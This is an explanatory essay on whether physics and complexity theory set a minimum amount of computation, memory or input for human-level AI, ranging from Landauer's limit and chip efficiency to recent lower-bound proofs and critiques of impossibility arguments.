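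In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the formula to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that turns its entire mass into energy for computing. It would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of around a billion degrees. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier used E = mc² and the uncertainty principle to derive a limit a quarter as large, 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The RTX 4090 is more than 36 orders of magnitude slower than Lloyd's laptop. Like Landauer's limit, these limits would be the same whether intelligence took a million operations per second or 10³⁰.

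The speed of light also limits how fast a program can run steps that each depend on the one before. Light travels 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond. If each step has to fetch data from memory 10 centimetres away, the signal must travel there and back, so the program can take at most 1.5 billion steps per second, however many processors the machine has. Human thought must use far fewer successive steps per second, because neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second. The speed of light therefore does not prevent a machine from matching human speed.

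### The room left in chips

Real chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips can become. Thermal noise would make a transistor switching at the Landauer energy unreliable, so a reliable one needs ten to a hundred times more. Each operation on 4-bit numbers also switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors and charges the wires between them. They assigned a range to each quantity, sampled from the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They convert this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, achieves.

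| Hardware | Operations per joule | Size of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 32 bits |
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 16 bits |
| Conventional chips at their limit (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 16 bits |
| Landauer limit at ten erasures per operation (Forethought) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 bits |

The central estimate could easily be off by a factor of five either way. It also covers only chips that erase bits, use electric charge and keep memory separate from the processor. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about two decades.

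A 450-watt card at this limit would perform 1.3 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than Metaculus's late-2025 median for human-level AI. So even if that median is right and nothing ever surpasses conventional chips, the energy needed for arithmetic doesn't rule out human-level AI on a single card. The card would also need enough memory and bandwidth, which this limit doesn't cover.

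Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adopts the 200-fold figure as its estimate of how much current chip technology can still improve, or about two orders of magnitude. It estimates a total improvement of about six orders of magnitude if chips approach Landauer's limit, and possibly more with reversible computing. The RTX 4090 is about eight orders of magnitude short of the limit, but Forethought starts from a higher efficiency of 10¹³ operations per joule, about fifty times what that card achieves with 32-bit numbers. Forethought calls its estimate a rough research note and expects software to contribute more than chips.

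### Dettmers's case against AGI

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) is the strongest physical case against AGI. It is by Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who is known for methods that let large models run on small hardware. He accuses AI forecasters of treating computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process. His strict definition of AGI includes physical work as well as office work.

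Dettmers begins with the work of moving data. A processor has to fetch data from elsewhere before it can combine them. Smaller transistors keep making the arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with moving data over a distance. A chip's caches, which are small stores of data close to the processor, all use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because their contents are further away. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. He thinks engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s but would have no way to supply it with data.

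Energy measurements support Dettmers on this point. According to Ho and colleagues, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, while an operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as more than 500 operations on it. Dettmers infers that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to physically optimal, because it combines local calculation with information from further away in about the simplest way possible.

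He then argues that the easy gains from graphics chips are over. He says their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and later generations improved through features engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and circuits built for multiplying matrices. Storing numbers in fewer bits also helped, but chips have already gone from 16 bits to 8 to 4, and he thinks going further would lose as much as it gained. He expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

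Dettmers's final premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each equal improvement in a model's quality takes ten times as much computation as the one before. While chips kept getting exponentially cheaper, companies could make one improvement after another at a roughly steady cost. Once chips stop improving, each improvement costs ten times as much as the last. Dettmers concludes that there is "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before further improvement becomes physically infeasible. He thinks the same limit would apply to a superintelligent AI, because improving itself would also take exponentially more resources.

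### Which parts are physics

Moving data takes energy, but designers can use less of it by reusing each number many times or by storing data where the processor needs them. Nobody knows how much data a mind has to move, so this energy requirement doesn't give us a minimum either.

The claim about 2018 concerns prices. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip is still growing exponentially if price is ignored, but that at the best available price it stopped growing more than a decade ago. Dettmers also writes that graphics chips will "no longer improve meaningfully", which is hard to reconcile with a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency still to come.

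The rule that linear progress needs exponential resources is a generalisation from experience. Dettmers's main example is particle physics, where each new experiment costs far more than the last. Whether AI progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. If a model's time horizon goes from two hours to four and then to eight, its progress is exponential in hours but linear in doublings. Dettmers also says that Moonshot and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, have matched the leading models with few resources. If so, better methods can make up for a lack of hardware, and capability could keep rising after chips stop improving. The forecast of one or two more years is therefore mostly an extrapolation of what companies can afford to build.

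AI models kept improving in the first of those years, although Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini model might signal a plateau, after which meaningful improvements might stop. METR's time horizons kept doubling every few months in 2026. By Cotra and Denain's figures, the loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as in the four years before. Better methods may have contributed as much to the improvement as more computing power did. Dettmers's longer deadline, the end of 2027, has not yet passed.

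### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice-president at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. According to a summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and finished models often use less than 10%. Perfect use of the same chips would make training about five times as fast and running the models more than ten times as fast. Fu also argues that existing models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips, before clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips were in use.

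Fu and Dettmers debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Fu said AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip's capacity is used. Despite his doubts about AGI, Dettmers urged listeners to use agents to avoid being left behind.

The problem Dettmers describes causes some of the idle capacity. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to fetch every parameter, which takes up two bytes at 16 bits, and perform about two operations with it, or about one operation per byte. Nvidia's B200 can do about 250 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it would use only 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity. Companies use more of it by serving many users with each fetch. Someone running a single conversation on an RTX 4090 can't do that and would use only about 1% of the card's capacity. Better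 software can recover part of the waste, but probably less than Fu's percentages suggest. Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much useful computation the industry can get from its chips, and either could be right regardless of how little computation intelligence requires.

### Whether the brain is near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, uses the same physics to compare brains with computers and argues that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency. If so, he expects AGI to become feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, with little room for rapid improvement afterwards. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could overtake it and keep improving for decades.

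A switch operating at exactly the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, would give the wrong result half the time. Cannell therefore estimates that a highly reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, more than fifty times that limit. He assumes that a bit uses this much energy for every nanometre it travels along a wire, which fits the energy use of wires in real chips fairly well. For the brain's wiring, at about 10 bits per second in each nerve fibre, the total is about 1 watt.

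Cannell treats each synapse, or connection between neurons, as a small analogue multiplier whose precision depends on how many charged particles carry the signal. Because random noise shrinks only with the square root of their number, each extra bit of precision takes four times as many particles. Eight bits take 4⁸, or 65,536, which he rounds to 100,000. All the brain's synapses together would then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for an organ its size.

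Cannell thinks energy also explains why the brain is so slow. The same design would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. For a fixed amount of power, a designer can have either a huge, slow memory or a small, fast one. Cannell estimates that a single graphics card from 2021 could do enough arithmetic for a network the size of the brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. A graphics card would also have to read all the connection strengths from memory a hundred times per second, which alone would take 300 kilowatts.

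The weakest step in Cannell's estimate is the assumption that sending a bit along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy per nanometre. Landauer's principle sets no such minimum, because sending a bit doesn't erase it. Cannell accepts that light and superconductors can carry signals over long distances with far less energy, but considers them impractical inside chips. That may be true, but then his figure is a limit of current engineering, not a law of nature.

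Cannell's synapse figure depends heavily on the assumed precision. He cites measurements of around 5 bits, which would take 1,024 particles instead of 65,536 and cut the minimum energy 64-fold. He argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total, even if most synapses are much less precise. Tkachenko's result is a more fundamental problem for the estimate, because the minimum energy in his elastic network doesn't grow with the number of multiplications. Cannell's estimates match several measured values to within a factor of ten, but he had some freedom in choosing the reliability and precision they assume.

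Even a brain at the limit of energy efficiency might perform far more operations than its tasks require. Suppose one chip uses the least possible energy, one unit, for each digit multiplication and follows the school method, while another uses ten units for each but follows Karatsuba's method. To multiply two 1,024-digit numbers, leaving out the additions, the first chip uses 1,048,576 units and the second about 590,000, because Karatsuba's method requires far fewer digit multiplications. Cannell says that his article doesn't directly address how well the brain's learned algorithms suit their tasks. His conclusion that AGI must wait until near the end of Moore's law therefore also depends on the premise that no program can do the brain's work in far fewer operations than the brain does.

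## What complexity theory has and has not proved

A proof of Cannell's premise would have to come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory tasks require. Its theorems cover every program of a given kind, including those nobody has written. OpenAI released a particularly clear example on 24 November 2026, a proof of how many operations it takes to compute a Fourier transform.

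The Fourier transform turns a recording of N samples into the strengths of the N frequencies that make it up. Each output is a weighted sum of all the samples, so computing each output separately takes about N² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which reuses partial sums across outputs and takes about N log₂ N operations. For four samples a, b, c and d, the algorithm computes a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d, then combines two of these to get each output, using eight operations instead of twelve. For a million samples, it takes about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

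For sixty years nobody knew whether the factor of log N in the fast Fourier transform's operation count was necessary. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N. OpenAI proved that fewer operations are not enough and that barely more are. With a million samples, taking the square root cuts the factor from 20 to roughly 4.5, so, leaving constants aside, a better method of this kind could reduce the number of operations at most four- or fivefold.

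The proof depends on an exactly defined task and a restricted kind of machine. The task is the Fourier transform, which has one right output for every input, and the machine is a linear circuit. Each gate in the circuit takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds the results. The proof counts only the gates, not the work of moving data. A linear circuit can't compare two samples or look up an answer in a table. A program on an ordinary computer can do both, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faster program.

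The restrictions can change the answer. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the transform needs about N log N gates if no weight is larger than 1. OpenAI's proof allows weights of any size, which lowers the minimum. Human-level AI is not an exactly defined task, and nobody wants to restrict the machine.

On the same day OpenAI settled how fast a circuit of additions and multiplications can multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about n³ steps, so its exponent is 3. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that Google DeepMind had lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August and OpenAI had lowered it to 2.25 in October. The November proof shows that 2.25 is the minimum. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely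 confident that the minimum exponent would turn out to be 2.

Today's AI models spend most of their operations multiplying matrices, but the lower bound on matrix multiplication is not a proven minimum for AI. It applies only to programs that must multiply arbitrary matrices exactly, and nobody has shown that intelligence requires that.

### Why such proofs are rare

Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by a counting argument, that most tasks are extremely hard. He considered Boolean circuits, in which each gate combines two bits into one. A yes-or-no question about n bits is defined by a table of 2ⁿ answers, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different questions. To specify a circuit with s gates, we choose one of 16 types for each gate and two inputs from at most n + s wires, which allows at most (16(n + s)²)^s circuits. With 100 input bits and 10²⁷ gates, that is about 2^(1.8 × 10²⁹) circuits for 2^(1.3 ×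 10³⁰) questions. Almost every question about 100 bits therefore needs more than 10²⁷ gates.

However, the count doesn't identify any particular hard question. For the specific questions that people want answered, the proved minimums were tiny. Until November 2026, the highest was about 3.1n gates for n input bits, proved by Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang. That is about 310 gates for 100 bits, and connecting all 100 inputs to the output already takes 99 gates. These minimums matter for programs too, because a program that finishes in T steps can be turned into a circuit with not many more than T gates.

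Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in 1994 why better proofs were hard to find. Most known arguments rely on a property that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack, and that a computer can check quickly from a function's table of answers. Anyone could use such a property to tell the output of a good cipher from true randomness. So if secure ciphers exist, arguments of this type can't prove large minimum sizes for general circuits.

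The same OpenAI paper that settled matrix multiplication also broke the record. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed this after the paper was published. The result concerns the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. For a list that takes up n bits, the minimum is about n(log n)^η gates, where η is some number above zero. This is the first proof that a natural problem needs more than a fixed number of gates per bit of input.

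Nobody knows how large η is. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked the proof by computer and extended it from the networks in OpenAI's paper to ordinary Boolean circuits. In this version, a circuit for a list of 2^w items of 2w bits each needs more than n(w^η − 3)/4 gates once w is large enough. If η were 0.1, this bound would be positive only for lists of more than 2^59,049 items. The theorem is a breakthrough, but it gives no useful bound for a list that fits in any computer.

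Some tasks need little more than the time it takes to read the input. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a new method by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, which is the best possible because any method has to read the network.

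| Task | Kind of machine | Proved minimum | Best known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of N samples | Linear circuit | About N√(log N) | About the same |
| Multiplying two n × n matrices | Arithmetic circuit | About n^2.25 | About the same |
| Permanent of an n × n matrix | Arithmetic circuit | More than any fixed power of n | About 2ⁿ |
| Checking an n-bit list for repeats | Boolean circuit | About n(log n)^η, η unknown | About n log n |

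The permanent of a matrix is the sum of all products that take exactly one number from each row and each column. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a lower bound on the computation needed to calculate it. That bound is far below what the best known method uses, and the true minimum could lie anywhere between the two.

The highest minimum anyone has proved for a natural task on general circuits, without relying on unproven assumptions, is a few gates per bit of input, times a factor that grows extremely slowly. Even if researchers agreed on an exact test of human-level intelligence, they could probably prove little more with present methods than that the machine has to read its input.

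### Tasks with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have no fastest program. For any speed-up that a computer can calculate, such as from t steps to log t, his speed-up theorem guarantees a yes-or-no problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all sufficiently long inputs. If the first program takes 2^1,000 steps on such an input, the second takes at most 1,000. A third program improves on the second by at least the same speed-up, though perhaps only on still longer inputs, and the sequence never ends.

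Blum built these problems to behave this way, and there is no sign that ordinary tasks do. For problems whose answers are quick to check, Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that one program is the fastest to within a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time and checks whatever they produce. But the constant doubles with every bit added to the length of the best program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's method could take 2^1,000 times as long as it does.

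Blum's theorem also doesn't affect C(T, s) when the test T has a fixed, finite list of questions. The number of steps a program takes is a whole number and can't keep falling forever, so some program must take the fewest. The theorem does rule out the general assumption that every task has a best possible rate at which its running time grows with the input.

### A widely believed minimum that was false

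Because proofs are so rare, complexity theorists usually work from conjectures. One of the most useful concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or b or not c". Trying every combination of values for n variables means checking up to 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better methods had reduced the time to about 1.31ⁿ steps, or under 10¹² for 100 variables.

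In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements must stop somewhere. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that for some number c above zero, every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In other words, programmers might get the base of 1.31ⁿ down further, but never arbitrarily close to 1. Paul Beame's lecture notes show how respectable such ideas were two years before the refutation. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, called it a "reasonable stronger conjecture" than P ≠ NP that the exponential running times of the best known methods reflect the true difficulty of these problems. (P ≠ NP is the unproved belief that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve.)

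In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

times a fixed power of the formula's size, where O(...) means "at most a constant times". The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any base above 1, the method eventually takes fewer steps than that base to the power n. Anthropic reached the same conclusion independently, and in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) the method also counts the solutions.

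The main evidence for the hypothesis had been that many capable people had looked for a faster method without finding one. About two years earlier, Gasarch had listed the reasons for several conjectures of this kind in a document he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He included those failed attempts but added that they were not mathematical evidence. Fortnow was more confident in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He granted that a stronger version of the hypothesis might be false, but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

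Many other minimum running times depended on these conjectures. For example, the standard way to find the fewest single-letter changes that turn one text into another takes about n² steps for texts of n letters. The stronger hypothesis implied that no method could do much better. That argument no longer holds, although, as Fortnow points out, the n² minimum may still be true.

The refutation doesn't help anyone solve formulas in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's settings that the method tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. Disproving a statement about how running time grows therefore need not change how long real problems take to solve, and a true statement of this kind may set no minimum running time for problems of realistic size.

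The refutation did not disprove P ≠ NP. Fortnow notes that the new method does not help with problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proofs about the permanent.

### Learning to behave like a human

Van Rooij and colleagues used complexity theory directly against human-level AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has an ideal learning method and can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. In the problem they call AI-by-Learning, the engineer has to use these examples to find a program A, at most K bits long, that satisfies

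Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random from B would be human-like in s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length in bits of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

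The standard is very low. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 2% of the time would beat it by a margin of 0.01. If building even that program were infeasible, building a convincing imitation of a person would be too.

Van Rooij and colleagues base their infeasibility argument on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that problems of this kind are NP-hard.

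Suppose M is a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and test the program it returns on fresh samples. If a perfect predictor exists, then after enough attempts M will return a program that is right noticeably more than half the time, say 60%. If no short program beats a coin toss, every program M returns will score about 50%. We could therefore use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and so to solve every problem in NP quickly.

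The conclusion that no such M exists depends on the unproved assumption that programs allowed to make random choices can't solve all NP problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most complexity theorists believe this. Assuming only that P ≠ NP isn't quite enough, because the procedure draws random samples.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict the assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, since the new running time for 3-SAT still grows faster than every fixed power of n. But it weakens the common inference from "NP-hard" to "exponentially slow". Under that assumption, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial running times. It doesn't rule out a running time of n^(log log n), for instance, which is about n^4.3 for an input of a million bits. So even a flawless version of the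 theorem wouldn't give a minimum number of operations for learning human-like behaviour.

### Whether the proof is about humans

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a more serious problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, he points out that nothing in the proof depends on the examples coming from people. The same steps would therefore prove that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of pictures, although programs have been learning to do so since 2012. They would also prove that no program can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of each picture's pixels.

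Guerzhoy traces the error to the paper's use of D in two senses. The informal part uses D for the distribution of situations and behaviours found among humans, but the formal proof lets D be any distribution from which a program can draw samples in polynomial time. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such D. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that the human distribution is one of the hard ones.

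The human distribution is highly structured. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and natural images have regularities that random dots lack. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT in general is NP-hard. A program can quickly solve a formula if every condition in it contains only two variables.

One possible defence is that D isn't completely arbitrary, since a program must be able to generate its samples quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement still allows distributions unrelated to people, such as one in which each "behaviour" is the situation scrambled by a cryptographic function.

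Another defence is that people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including encryption with a secret key, so some human behaviour is that hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, and notes that their written working would make learning easier if the data included it. A machine could also fail to predict messages encrypted with a key it doesn't know and still be human-level, because other people can't predict them either.

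### No free lunch

A related argument against general intelligence is based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, no learner is better on average than any other across all possible problems. Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight three-bit strings, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Two rules fit those answers, one with "yes" for the last string and one with "no". Averaged over all possible rules, every learner gets that string right half the time, whether it is a sophisticated program or a coin flip.

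The average gives equal weight to every rule, and nearly all rules are patternless, like most of the functions in Shannon's count. A learner can do well in the actual world if its built-in assumptions, or inductive bias, suit the patterns there. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn to recognise images easily because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Guerzhoy argues that any proof of intractability would have to deal with such biases, because a well-chosen one might make learning feasible where blind search is infeasible. He adds that nobody knows whether engineers will ever find a suitable bias for human-level AI.

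Children learn to behave like humans, so a suitable bias exists. But evolution produced it, and its existence doesn't show how much computation engineers would need to find a similar one.

Programs also often succeed at tasks that are hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his informal proofs. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had not imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves less than five years later. The models could do this without a proof that P = NP because the theorems mathematicians care about are not worst cases.

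Guerzhoy concludes that van Rooij and colleagues' result is not a real lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Their theorem is sound for learning from arbitrary data, but it sets no minimum difficulty for learning from data produced by people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

### Arguments that no computer could do it

Landgrebe and Smith think that computers can't reproduce a mind, however much computing power is available, because nobody can model one adequately. They base this on the nature of complex systems, which take in energy, alter their own structure and respond differently in each new context, so equations fitted to their past behaviour soon stop applying.

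William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied in 2024 that they had shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible or that nobody will develop other kinds of theory. He also doubted that a machine needs a perfect model of the human mind to be intelligent.

Weather simulations support Rapaport's last point. No one can predict whether it will rain in Toronto on a given day next year, but a good simulation produces realistic rain. Similarly, a machine might think as well as a person without reproducing what any particular person would have thought. Landgrebe and Smith also argued in a 2019 paper that computers can't pass the Turing test. Since then, judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment have taken a language model for the human more than half the time. Five minutes of typed chat is a lenient version of the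 test, but the model passed it without anyone having written equations for conversation.

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 based their case on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules F that covers basic arithmetic and that a machine can apply, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood about arithmetic. So F can't prove G, which means G is true.

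Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some such F. The mathematician can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true, but F can't prove it, so the mathematician can do something that F can't. Lucas and Penrose conclude that human mathematical understanding is not equivalent to any program. Penrose then looked for an unknown, non-computable physical process in the brain.

The weak point, which Hilary Putnam identified before Lucas published, is that G is true only if F is consistent. Gödel's argument establishes "if F is consistent, then G", but F can prove that too. To go further than F, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. Nobody can be sure that rules complicated enough to describe their own reasoning are consistent, and people do contradict themselves. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of logic that seemed plainly sound to him, until Bertrand Russell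 found a contradiction in it in 1901.

AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. This makes it harder to believe that advanced mathematics depends on something no computer can do, though it doesn't directly refute Lucas and Penrose, because a machine can find proofs while staying within a fixed set of rules.

A further difficulty for every claim that human abilities are beyond any program is that, in principle, a program exists that passes any conversation test of limited length. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses one that looks up its replies in a table of every possible conversation up to some length, each with a reply that a sensible person might give. For conversations of up to 2,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100, the table would have about 10^4,000 entries. Nobody could ever build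 it, but a program that consults it is easy to describe. The only open question is how small and fast a program that passes such a test can be.

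## How much an intelligent machine must store and take in

A machine has to read whatever input its task depends on and store whatever knowledge it can't get some other way. These minimums are easier to argue for than those from complexity theory, because they only require counting bits. Critics have used both against Yudkowsky's guess that a superintelligence could run a human-level mind on a 286.

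### Too many pixels for a 286

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cites an online critic who argued that a 286 chip is too slow for real-time vision, which takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A small picture of 320 × 240 pixels has 76,800 pixels, so video at 25 frames a second has 1.92 million pixels per second, while a 286 executes about one million instructions per second. The chip would fall behind even at one instruction per pixel, and at five it would need to be almost ten times as fast.

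The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a minimum only if the task depends on every pixel of such a stream. At 160 × 120 pixels and ten frames a second, the chip receives 192,000 pixels per second and can spend about five instructions on each. A program could instead examine one small patch of the picture and skip most of the rest. People do something similar. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) points out that human vision is sharp only near the point of gaze, and that the feeling of seeing the whole scene in detail is an illusion. Blind people also have human-level intelligence without any video feed.

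The objection nearly disappears if the machine only has to exchange text. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour of all kinds runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, a typist who copies 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Memory champions take in random binary digits at 5 bits per second, a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspects the cube beforehand at 12, and people reading English take in 28 to 45. A 286 could run about 100,000 instructions for each bit the typist produces, and more than 20,000 for each bit a fast reader takes in.

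These rates count only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a machine that has to pick out the few relevant bits itself may need a lot of computation. These rates are also a poor guide to robots. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they believe occupies most of the nervous system.

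Even for text, a low rate of output can take a lot of computation. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, whether after examining three positions or 200 million. A rate of ten bits per second therefore implies only a tiny minimum of computing power for reading and writing, and no minimum for the thinking in between.

The other objection to the 286 is that it can address only 16 MB of memory. Byrnes has a hunch that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge to be enough, and that the chip is too slow to work out on demand whatever it can't store. To establish a minimum, someone would have to show how many bits a human-level machine must hold.

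### Legg's theorem about predictors

Shane Legg proved a minimum of this kind for programs that predict, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Each predictor guesses the next digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language.

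To prove this, we can build a sequence for any predictor by always writing the opposite of what it predicts, so that it is wrong every time. If a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 101010 and so on. A program can generate the sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Any predictor much simpler than n bits therefore fails on some sequence simpler than n bits.

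This minimum applies to every program. It is nearly exact, because Legg describes a predictor that learns all the sequences in question and is only slightly more complex than n bits. He adds that the result also applies to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. Learning every environment up to a high level of complexity would raise a machine's score under the formula for universal intelligence, but it would require a long program.

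The theorem constrains human-level AI much less, because people can't learn every simple sequence either. For example, a cipher program a few thousand bits long can produce digits that nobody can tell from random ones. A simple predictor can also learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. A million random digits followed by endless zeros have a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million digits. Nobody has shown that human-level work requires learning all sequences of complexity up to any large n, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many megabytes a human-level AI needs.

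The theorem also assumes unlimited running time, which lets a short program do a lot. Legg describes one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence some program can write while reaching the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, finds the first one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts that program's next digit. By the hundredth digit this takes about 2²⁰² steps, or 6 × 10⁶⁰. If time didn't matter, the minimum length would be small for any sequence a real computer could produce. The theorem doesn't show how long a program must be if it also has to keep up with a person.

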